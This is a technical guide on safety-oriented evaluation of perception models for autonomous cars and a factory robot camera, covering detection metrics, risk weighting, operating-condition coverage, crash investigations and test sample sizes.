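Suppose the sign is 75 centimetres wide and the car estimates its distance from the size of the box. With an IoU limit of 0.5, a box can be at most 25 centimetres too far to one side and still count as correct, so sideways errors stay well within 1.2 metres. Distance errors can be much larger. When the sign is 80 metres away, a centred box with half the correct area also reaches an IoU of 0.5, but it places the sign about 113 metres away. Keeping the distance error below 1.2 metres at that range would require an IoU of about 0.97.

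The justification can succeed for one model if the team fixes the confidence threshold, the IoU limit and the test data, and then measures all three safety requirements directly. But the team then no longer needs the mAP limit as a pass mark. The limit is still useful earlier, for discarding the weakest of dozens of candidate models.

### Separate limits at one threshold

The simplest alternative is to keep the requirements apart. At a fixed confidence threshold c, the team calculates two rates:

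Miss rate(c) = frames with a missed sign / frames with a sign

False-alarm rate(c) = frames with a false alarm / frames without a sign

The model passes only if both rates are within their limits at the same c. Unlike precision, the false-alarm rate doesn't change when the team adds more empty frames of the same kind. With ten times as many empty frames, Detector B would raise 900 false alarms before finding the last 20 signs. Its AP would drop from 0.90 to about 0.82, but its false-alarm rate would still be 9%. The team can also report the share of signs that the model places more than 1.2 metres from their true position.

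Someone still has to choose c. Oksuz and colleagues propose the threshold that minimises their own score, the LRP error:

LRP = (sum of position errors + false alarms + misses) / (correct detections + false alarms + misses)

Each position error lies between 0 and 1. The formula shows the three kinds of error, but it gives the same weight to a missed stop sign and a falsely detected one. A project with different limits for the two should use those limits to choose the threshold.

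### Near misses and late detections

Even a correct overall miss rate can hide where the misses occur. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022; current online version 2025) therefore separates near pedestrians from distant ones. It also criticises a common benchmark for leaving out anyone less than 65% visible, a group that can include a person standing directly in front of the car.

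Feifel and colleagues divide clearly visible pedestrians by the distance that an emergency brake needs:

d = 2 m + 4 m + v²/(2μg) + v · t

The first two terms are a safety margin and the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. At a speed v of 30 km/h, on a slippery road (μ = 0.3) and with a processing time t of 0.4 seconds, the other two terms round up to 12 and 4 metres, which brings the total to 22 metres. In the test images, 348 clearly visible pedestrians were nearer than this and 1,269 were further away, so the usual score depended mostly on the distant ones.

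The researchers trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. The table gives the average miss scores, each combining nine levels of false alarms. The right-hand column covers only nearby pedestrians and counts only "ghost detections", which are false alarms unrelated to any real pedestrian.

| Network design | Usual benchmark | Near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
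| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The designs that came second and last on the benchmark swapped places when ranked on nearby pedestrians. Some of the gaps between designs are no larger than the differences between training runs of the same design, so the exact order is uncertain.

Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest confidence threshold at which each detector missed the fewest near pedestrians. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed one at the lowest threshold the researchers used. The best threshold varied widely even between networks of the same design, so a team has to set it again after every retraining. Finding the near pedestrians also meant accepting ghost detections, and the best detector in this respect still produced about one for every two images.

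The method has two limits that matter for safety. The near group contains only people who are clearly visible, so a child half hidden by a parked car belongs to another category, however close the child is. The boundary also depends on speed. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres, so a team that kept the 22-metre boundary would leave out people the car could no longer avoid.

When a detector has several chances to find someone, the time of the first detection can matter more than the share of images in which it detects them. *CaTDet* (2018) defines delay as the number of frames between an object's first appearance and its first detection. A detector could shorten its delay by reporting more boxes, so *CaTDet* compares detectors at thresholds that give them the same precision. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, tested many detectors this way on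 video and found that most methods greatly increased the delay while largely preserving average precision (AP).

The average delay is still too coarse for a safety requirement. If the robot camera detects 99 workers in the first image and the hundredth after 20 images, the average delay is only 0.2 images, even though the arm would have hit the hundredth worker. The robot teams already count the share of approaches with eight misses in a row, which would reveal that failure.

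### Weighting errors by the risk of collision

A road scene contains many objects at once, and most of them are no danger to the car. Several research groups therefore give each object a weight. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) argues that the usual measures reward finding every object, whereas a car mainly needs to find those that could interfere with its driving. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes a model that combines three factors into a weight κ for each object: its distance, whether its path crosses the car's, and the time to collision. Safety-weighted recall is then:

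Weighted recall = sum of κ over detected objects / sum of κ over all objects

Suppose a pedestrian just ahead has a weight of 0.9 and five distant pedestrians have weights of 0.1 each. A detector that misses only the near pedestrian has an ordinary recall of 5/6, or 83%, but a weighted recall of 0.5/1.4, or 36%.

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, also include the likely severity of injury. They presented the work at a conference in 2020 and posted it online in December 2025. They start from ordinary measures of detection and tracking, then multiply the result by a factor for the worst collision that a missed object could cause. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. They also lower the score for late detections.

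For their main example, they took a scene from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and increased the vehicles' speeds so that a collision would follow. The detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing false, so precision is 100% and recall is 56%. One of the four it misses is a cyclist in the car's path. A collision would probably kill the cyclist, so the safety score is 0.

Among three real detectors tested on KITTI recordings, the new safety score reversed the mAP ranking of one pair. Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

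In 2025 the same research group published a simpler successor. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 for each object: criticality, which rises as a collision gets closer, and severity, which comes from statistics of real accidents. For the time to collision (TTC) in seconds, the first number is:

Criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

The score is almost 1 when a collision is one second away and almost 0 when it is four seconds away. The worst object then counts 16 times and the second worst four times, so many good detections can't easily outweigh one dangerous miss.

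In an example from Gamerdinger and colleagues, a car approaches a junction and doesn't detect a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two get closer. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car detects most of the other objects. Across 159 simulated crash scenarios, average recall was 95%, while the object safety score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. The researchers used statistical sensor models that they could set to miss particular objects, so the results show that the score reacts to dangerous misses as intended, but they don't show how often real detectors would produce such misses.

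### Measuring the effect on the vehicle's plan

Another approach uses the vehicle's own planning software to decide which errors matter. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) runs a learned planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives probabilities for where the car will be over the next few moments. The metric, PKL, adds up the differences:

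PKL = Σ D(p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects)), summed over future time steps

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the detector misses a parked car that doesn't affect the route, PKL stays near zero. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to every entry in a detection competition and found that it correlated only somewhat with mAP.

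PKL doesn't tell a safety engineer whether the car braked for nothing or failed to brake at all. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, keep these cases apart and express both in physical units. For a miss, they calculate the hardest braking that would have been necessary during the error. If the missed object is stationary, the formula is:

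Braking = v² / (2 · (R − v · t))

Here v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time. A car at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs to brake at 3.7 m/s² if it detects the object at 30 metres. At 15 metres, it needs to brake at 8.9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. For a false alarm, Kaul and colleagues add up the speed the car would lose while the false detection lasts. One false detection of a car lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the vehicle by 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h.

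The separate figures show a trade-off between two detectors on the nuScenes recordings. For cars, BEVFusion's false alarms would have caused less than a tenth as much total speed loss as AB3DMOT's. But BEVFusion had 919 misses that required braking of at least 4 m/s², against AB3DMOT's 696, so a safety engineer and a passenger might well prefer different detectors.

Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. Many of the errors above the thresholds were probably harmless too, because the method doesn't take lane positions into account. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their metrics for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying a system.

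### Which scores predict collisions

If a metric measures safety, detectors that score better on it should cause fewer collisions. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz et al., 2023) tested this with 16 detectors in the same simulated car. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

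| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| AP with more weight on near objects | 0.955 |
| Ordinary AP | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 |

Ordinary AP did surprisingly well, and weighting by distance improved it. The two planning-based scores did worst. One possible reason is that they penalise a harmless detour as much as a dangerous one, since a path half a metre further from a cyclist differs from the original as much as one half a metre closer. The experiment used only one planner and did not include PKL, but its results are a good reason not to rely on planning-based scores alone.

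Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a weaker result for mAP. In their earlier simulations, mAP had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, compared with 0.925 for a score that includes their own safety measure. That measure checks whether a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no further away than the object really is. Ordinary IoU can be the same whether a detector places a truck two metres too close, which makes the car brake early, or two metres too far away, in which case the car may hit it.

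The gap between 0.903 and 0.699 suggests that such correlations depend on the detectors, the planner and the simulated traffic. The correlations also describe how detectors differ from one another, so a detector could rank first on the best metric and still miss its safety target by a factor of ten.

Liao and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing what a model learns. They developed a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car, and used it to train SparseDrive, which detects objects and plans the car's path. Averaged over ten training runs, the model's collision rate on recorded traffic fell by almost 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. However, its usual detection score also got worse, falling from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team that chose between the two versions by that score would have picked the one with more collisions. Because the traffic was recorded,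 other drivers could not react to the car as they would on a road.

The same idea made roadside sensors look less useful. Adding roadside lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to a car's own lidar raised ordinary mAP from the car's viewpoint by 10.5 percentage points, but by only 0.7 points when the metric penalised boxes placed too far from the car. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far away.

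### Who decides the weights

Weighted scores depend on judgements that a safety engineer may not share. There is no standard definition of a critical object, and existing formulas disagree widely. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) compared several formulas on simulated accidents. One based on time to collision identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical. Another identified 97%, but about nine in ten of the pedestrians it flagged were not labelled critical. The researchers chose the rules that set these labels.

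Severity is just as contentious, because the accident statistics in EPSM include the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h, EPSM's formulas give a severity of about 0.74 for missing an 80-year-old and about 0.56 for missing a 20-year-old. Older people do suffer worse injuries, but a company would have to explain why its test penalises missing a younger pedestrian less.

Volk and colleagues rated a score between 0.4 and 0.6 as "good", but EPSM, which adapts their scale, rates the same range as "bad". Both describe the range as a low probability of minor injuries. A safety engineer could therefore pass or fail a machine-learning team's score of 0.5 depending on which paper they had read.

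A weighted average can also hide the errors it was meant to reveal. If 20 pedestrians each have a weight of 0.9 and the detector misses one, weighted recall is 95%, the same as ordinary recall. In EPSM's simulated crashes, the average object safety score of 0.70 falls in the range labelled "good", even though the worst frame scored 0.02. On a simulated country road, Volk and colleagues gave a score of 0.79 to a detector that found only 14% of the labelled objects, because the object it mostly missed was too far away to matter. The score may be right for that scene, but a reviewer can't tell from the number alone.

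The safety engineer should therefore approve the weights before the test and see the individual errors behind the result. Weights are useful for deciding which of several thousand misses to examine first. For the pass mark, the robot team is better off with separate limits on late detections and needless stops, and a list of every approach in which the arm would not have stopped in time, so that a good average can't make up for missing the worker who crouched beside the bench.

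## Deciding which conditions the metrics must cover

A limit on late detections is meaningful only in conditions where someone has tested it. So before collecting test data, the two teams have to agree on which conditions each metric needs a separate result for.

### Two sources for one list

Safety engineers start from the ODD and add exposure, which is how often each condition occurs in use. They also consider accident records and foreseeable misuse, meaning behaviour the manufacturer didn't intend but could have predicted. In the workshop, a worker might lean across the bench to free a jammed part while the arm is moving, or hang a jacket where it blocks part of the camera's view.

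Engineers can use accident records to correct wrong assumptions. About 18% of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur on freeways and highways. In UL Solutions' interview *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the functional safety engineer Kaushik Madala says that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway.

Machine-learning engineers know where networks tend to fail. According to the National Academies, distant objects are often ambiguous in camera images, especially in low light, rain, fog, snow, smoke or dust. A network can also learn the wrong clue. One system that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If everyone in the robot's training images wears a high-visibility vest, the network may learn to detect vests and miss a visitor in a dark coat.

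A team can also measure which conditions are associated with errors. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) ran three camera and three lidar detectors on nuScenes recordings. They examined how factors such as distance, posture, speed, occlusion and weather related to whether each pedestrian was detected. They first analyzed each factor alone, then trained a separate model to predict the errors from all the factors together.

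Distance, apparent size and occlusion mattered most for the camera detectors. The lidar detectors depended more on posture and movement, and missed moving people less often than people who were standing, sitting or lying down. One of them, PointPillars, behaved quite differently from the other two. Teams therefore have to review the list of conditions whenever the sensor or the network changes. If the robot project switched to lidar to cope with the evening lighting, a worker kneeling motionless could become harder to detect.

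Weather seemed to have little influence, but the recordings included no fog or heavy rain. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, whereas fog typically means less than half a kilometre. Rain never exceeded 3.4 millimetres an hour, and heavy rain starts at about six. Kuznietsov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A team that overlooked it might drop fog from its list of conditions based on data that contained no fog.

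### A checklist by type

The table gives a starting point for the joint meeting, with examples for the robot camera and for a car.

| Type | Conditions to consider | Robot camera | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and air | Rain, fog, snow, smoke, dust | Welding smoke | Dust blowing across the road |
| Light | Darkness, glare, sudden changes | Half the lights off in the evening | Low sun straight ahead |
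| Sensor state | Dirt, blur, noise, dead pixels, shifted mounting | Oil film on the lens | Blurred images at high speed |
| Scene | Distance, background, obstacles, reflections | Bench hiding the floor | Stop sign half covered by leaves |
| People | Posture, clothing, occlusion, speed, size, carried objects | Kneeling worker in dark overalls | Child behind a parked car |
| Behaviour | Haste, rule-breaking, misuse | Reaching in to free a jammed part | Crossing away from a crosswalk |
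| Combinations | Conditions that are harmless alone | Kneeling behind a crate in the evening | Fog, low light and a partly covered sign |

Each entry needs a measurable boundary. "Evening lighting" could mean less than 150 lux at floor level, and "heavy rain" more than six millimetres an hour. Without these boundaries, two annotators will sort the same images into different conditions. Each entry should also record where the condition came from and how often it occurs, so the teams can update it when the workshop changes.

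The network doesn't have to handle every condition on the list, because other software can screen out some images first. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, this software checks each image and may reject it if it is too dark or noisy, or if the camera is damaged. The vehicle could then switch to a safe state. Someone has to test this software too. The National Academies warn that if a system uses a learned model to check whether it is still inside its ODD, that model's errors can threaten safety.

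### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the limits Uber had set for its tests in the area. Uber allowed the car to drive at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads other than highways, but not in heavy rain or snow, and set no limit on lighting.

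These limits describe the surroundings and leave out how people behave. According to the NTSB, the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each switch, it discarded the record of her movement and then predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

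The system did not recognise that the woman was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. The software also delayed braking for one second as a precaution against false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it struck her.

The system had detected an object early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. It needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake. A test that only counted detected objects would have recorded a success despite the crash.

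Uber's software could sometimes predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. A useful test condition would therefore have been a person with a bicycle crossing outside a crosswalk in the dark, with a metric for how accurately the software predicted their path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes.

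The missing condition doesn't explain the whole accident. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It named Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor.

### 52,000 images for 1,728 combinations

The number of combinations grows quickly as the teams list more conditions. Hawkins requires the sign detector to reach its minimum mAP across six features, and describes that list as simplified.

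| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for data on each "viable" one, so the team can first remove those that can't occur. If it rules out glare in the dark, 1,296 remain. If it also rules out glare in the heaviest rain or fog, 918 remain. Both exclusions could be wrong, though, because oncoming headlights cause glare at night and the sun sometimes comes out during a downpour. A safety engineer should check each exclusion before the team removes any combinations.

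The data set has about 52,000 images in 43 sign classes, or roughly 1,200 per class. Even if the images were spread evenly over the 918 remaining combinations of conditions, each class would have only one or two images per combination. The team sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, which leaves each class with about one test image for every four combinations. Most real images probably show dry weather and daylight, so many combinations would have no images of a given class.

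The published check examines the levels of rain, fog and glare separately. It shows that there are too few images with heavy rain, but it doesn't reveal empty cells, which are combinations of conditions with no images. A data set with 300 images of rainy days and 300 of dry nights would pass such a check even though it has no images of rainy nights.

The table omits some conditions altogether, including snow, a dirty lens and the country where the car drives. The images come from Germany, but the car is meant for British roads. The team removed the signs that don't apply in the UK, but the images still lack British signs that aren't used in Germany.

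### Making the grid smaller

The simplest way to shrink the grid is to merge levels. With two levels per feature, only 64 combinations remain, and if the images were spread evenly, each sign class would have about 19 per combination. But merging can hide differences. If the detector finds 95% of 900 signs in drizzle and half of 100 signs in a downpour, its recall for a merged "rain" level is 90.5%. The teams should merge levels only where a pilot test shows similar results.

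Madala suggests narrowing the list of conditions according to the model's task. A model that only detects pedestrians needs tests for clothing and background colour but not for types of vehicle. Its test scenes should still include vehicles, because they hide people.

Pairwise coverage keeps all the levels but requires only that every pair of values appear together at least once. The six features have 183 such pairs, and about 20 well-chosen combinations can cover them all. This works well for conventional software when two settings together cause a fault and one run is enough to reveal it. A learned model may succeed on one foggy image and fail on the next, so each of the 20 combinations needs many images. Pairwise coverage can also miss a dangerous combination of three values. Fog, ambient light and obscuration can combine in 36 ways, and 20 tests can include at most 20 of them. Patel and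 colleagues describe a method that uses combinatorial testing to generate driving scenarios and note that it depends on expert knowledge.

Another option is to rank the combinations by exposure, severity and suspected weakness, and use most of the images for the highest-ranked ones. Hawkins has people outside the development team assemble the final test data. They add images at the extremes of each range and combinations that are difficult for human drivers or have caused problems for earlier automated vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

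A ranking includes only the conditions that somebody has listed, so it leaves out the scenarios that ISO 21448 classifies as unknown and hazardous. The robot teams could reserve part of their test for a week of ordinary, unscripted work, which may reveal postures or habits that nobody mentioned in the meeting.

Synthetic images can fill cells that are rare or dangerous to record. Hawkins's team uses simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then inspects a random sample of the results. The National Academies call the mismatch between simulated and real data "sim-to-real shift". It is especially hard to notice when the same formula generates the fog in both the training and test images, because the network may learn to handle that formula and still fail in real fog. Even a few dozen real foggy images, kept out of training, would give the team a real-world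 comparison.

### How much fog the sign detector can handle

Hawkins considers fog especially difficult for the car's camera. The test team added increasing amounts of artificial haze to images and recorded the level at which the detector stopped meeting its requirement. The selected model kept an mAP of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

To use this result, a safety engineer has to translate it into metres of visibility. Suppose the haze level is the share of grey that the software mixes into each pixel, as in simple fog models. If visibility V is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, the equivalent haze level for a sign at distance d is:

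Haze level = 1 − 0.05^(d/V)

The detector has to find stop signs from 80 metres. At that distance, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility drops to 100 metres, the haze level at 80 metres rises to 0.91, far beyond the range in which the detector passed. The haze level would fall to 0.5 only when the car was 23 metres from the sign, so the ODD would have to exclude such fog or limit the car's speed in it.

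The aim was to show that the detector performs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins gives no figure for human drivers and doesn't say which haze level counts as "high" fog, so the result alone supports neither the comparison with human drivers nor a claim about high fog. The result also covers only haze, without the darkness and partly hidden signs that the test team considered most difficult.

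### How an average hides a bad condition

Madala notes that a pedestrian detector with 95% accuracy overall may be more or less accurate for people of particular ages or in particular styles of clothing. The following invented results for the robot camera illustrate how large the difference can be.

| Condition | Share of test images with people | Share of approaches in the workshop | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
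| Standing, day | 80% | 60% | 96% |
| Standing, evening | 15% | 30% | 92% |
| Crouching, day | 4% | 5% | 85% |
| Crouching, evening | 1% | 5% | 30% |

Overall recall on the test images is 94.3%. Weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in the workshop lowers it to 91%. Both figures are above the 88% that the teams derived from their limit of 5 dangerous failures in 100 million approaches.

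The arm fails to stop only after eight misses in a row, so the teams have to calculate the failure probability for each condition before they average. If misses are independent, a worker who crouches in the evening has a 0.7⁸, or 5.8%, chance of being missed eight times. Since 5% of approaches are of this kind, the arm would fail to stop in about 29 of every 10,000 approaches, which is 58,000 times the limit. A team that used the average recall of 91% instead would calculate fewer than 5 failures per billion approaches and conclude that the robot was safe.

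To weight the conditions correctly, the teams use Pai's formula. They multiply each condition's failure probability, rather than its recall, by its share of approaches and add up the results.

A floor requires a minimum recall in every condition, however rare. Crouching by day, with 85% recall, would fail a floor of 88%, even though it adds only about 1.3 failures in 100 million approaches and would be acceptable by itself under the weighted limit.

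The weighted limit can in turn accept results that a floor would reject. If someone crouched beside the arm in the evening only once in ten million approaches, the total would stay within the limit, but that person would still face a 5.8% chance of the arm not stopping. The weighted limit also depends on exposure estimates, which can be out of date as soon as somebody moves a parts bin. A floor of 88% would keep the robot within its target whatever the mix of conditions, provided misses are independent.

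The robot teams could use both the weighted limit, to meet the safety target, and a floor, to protect the worker in the worst condition. If the network doesn't meet the floor in some condition, they can improve the network or exclude that condition from the ODD, provided the factory can prevent it from occurring.

### Estimating recall for each situation with CUBICS

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this idea into a method for updating the results as new data arrive. They divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and count successes and failures separately for each. The estimate for a situation starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

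Estimated recall = (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

Uncertainty = 2 / (found + missed + 2)

With no data, the estimated recall is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. If the only data point is a missed truck on a foggy night, the estimate falls to 33% and the uncertainty to 0.67, whereas ordinary recall would be zero.

The researchers tested the method on YOLOv12, a modern object detector, using 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving recordings.

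| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The foggy images contain so few people that they barely affect the total. If the detector had missed all 22, overall recall would still have rounded to 65.3%. Herd and colleagues treat this mainly as a need for more data, as they do when recall looks adequate but uncertain. That is too generous to the detector, because if its true recall in fog were 65% and the 22 people were independent cases, it would find five or fewer less than once in 10,000 such tests. The team does need more foggy images, but it already has good reason to suspect that the detector performs poorly in fog.

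CUBICS also combines the situations into one figure, weighted by how often each occurs. In this experiment the weighted recall was again 65.3%, because the weights came from the same set of images. Its stated uncertainty was about 21 times higher than for the simple total, because it included the poorly tested situations. The weighted figure is more informative when a safety engineer supplies the exposure for a particular place. If one in ten encounters with people were in fog at dawn or dusk, recall would fall to about 61%.

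A vehicle can't always tell which situation it is in. If it is 80% sure that it is raining, CUBICS assigns 0.8 of a miss to rain and 0.2 to dry weather. Recording the wrong situation outright is more harmful. If 1% of the people seen on clear days were wrongly recorded under foggy dawn, the estimated recall for foggy dawn would rise from 25% to 51%. By Herd and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty would also fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would look better supported, even though they conclude that such mistakes don't lead to overconfident results.

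The method has other limits, most of which its developers acknowledge. It counts missing a distant, hidden person the same as missing someone close by. It can overlook a weakness within a situation, such as poor detection of people in dark clothing at night. Every added condition also multiplies the number of situations, so an ODD with dozens of conditions would leave many cells almost empty.

### Glare and dust in front of Tesla's cameras

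Poor visibility belongs on almost any list of conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system, relies on cameras to detect the road ahead. It includes software that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In March 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA upgraded its investigation of this software. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

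NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents for review. In the crashes NHTSA had examined, Tesla's software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. The conditions that concern NHTSA include glare and particles in the air. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

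Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. The regulator believes some may have gone unreported as a result. A company that doesn't label visibility in its records will struggle to calculate results for each condition, before and after release.

NHTSA still describes the defect as alleged. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for more evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which reads much like a specification for reporting by condition. It asks for the maximum distances for detecting and for classifying an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where severity varies, Tesla has to state measurable values such as the visibility range. Tesla also has to list the conditions the system can't recognise and, for those it can, state how long it takes to recognise them and alert the driver.

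The robot teams could use the same layout. Their table would give the greatest distance at which the network reliably detects a standing, kneeling or partly hidden worker, both with all the lights on and with half of them off.

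## How much testing is needed when errors repeat

A result for crouching workers in evening light is unreliable if it comes from too few cases, so the teams have to decide how many people, approaches or images to test in each condition. That number depends heavily on whether the network's errors repeat, because a thousand images of the same missed worker may contain little more information than one.

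### Nine frames in a robot cell

Kurzidem and colleagues ran into this problem in their study of person detection beside a robot arm. Their laboratory imitates a production hall, with the arm in the middle, people working beside it and driverless vehicles carrying goods. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera may be visible to another. The researchers looked for scenes in which common detectors perform poorly, and recorded more whenever they found a new difficulty.

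Their detector missed about a quarter of the 7,532 labelled people in the test set. If frames are independent, the probability that it misses someone in nine consecutive frames is about 4 in a million. The safety engineer has to multiply this probability by the number of demands an hour to compare it with the limit of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If each demand gives the detector one group of nine frames, the system stays within the limit at up to two demands an hour. At 60 demands an hour, it would need 12 frames per demand. Someone who works beside the arm for an hour appears in 4,000 successive groups of nine frames at ten images a second. If nine misses in a row were enough to restart the arm, it would restart beside that person about once every 61 hours.

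Waiting for more frames also gives people time to get closer. The study's ODD assumes that people walk at up to 1.6 metres a second and move their arms and legs at up to 2 metres a second. At ten images a second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds, during which a person can walk 1.4 metres or move an arm or leg 1.8 metres.

The researchers also deliberately filled the test set with difficult scenes. This is good for finding weaknesses, but the resulting miss rate doesn't describe an ordinary shift. To estimate an hourly miss rate, the teams would need to know how often each kind of scene occurs in the factory.

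### People the detector never finds

If misses are independent, each extra frame cuts the probability of failure to a quarter. If the detector misses some people in every frame, extra frames don't help those people at all. Let s be the share of people it always misses and q its miss rate for everyone else:

P(missed in all n frames) = s + (1 − s) · qⁿ

The table compares two detectors that both miss 25% of people per frame. The first makes independent errors, and the second never detects 1% of people.

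| Frames combined | Independent misses | 1% of people always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 1.0003% |
| 20 | About 1 in a trillion | 1% |

With ten approaches an hour, the second detector would fail about once every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the limit. The overall miss rate is the same for both detectors, so the team can't use it to tell which one they have.

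Kurzidem and colleagues restate their independence condition as the absence of systematic errors and functional insufficiencies. Yet they identify three groups of functional insufficiencies in their own system:

| Weakness | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A carried box hides most of the person | Three cameras with different views |
| Unusual posture | A person lies down, crouches or ties a shoe | A motion detector that doesn't use machine learning |
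| Unexpected appearance | A person wears a fire-protection suit | More varied training data (suggested) |

All three can last much longer than nine frames, or 0.9 seconds. A person wearing a fire-protection suit, for example, keeps it on for far longer than that. The condition therefore doesn't hold for the people most at risk. The researchers leave these weaknesses for the next round of development, so the nine-frame calculation is an intermediate result and shouldn't be used as proof that the system is safe.

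According to *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019), misses persist because detection depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, which change little from one moment to the next. The paper therefore gives each tracked object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which can change over time.

In one of their examples, a laser-based detector misses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is distant and its black surface absorbs the laser light. Before the misses, the tracking software calculated a 99.9% probability that the car was there. If the software assumes that misses are independent and each has a 5% probability, three misses reduce the probability that the car is there to 11%, and the software treats the car as probably gone. If the software accounts for the hidden state, the probability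 falls only to 87.5%. A false assumption of independence can therefore cause errors in the running system as well as in the safety calculation.

Some misses are brief. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines cases in which a detector loses an object for a single frame although its scores just before and after are high. Combining frames works well for these misses. The robot teams need to find out how many of their misses are this brief and how many last for a whole approach.

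### Sample sizes with no misses allowed

The simplest test allows no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of getting through N independent samples without a miss is (1 − p)ᴺ. For 95% confidence, the team chooses N so that a detector at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

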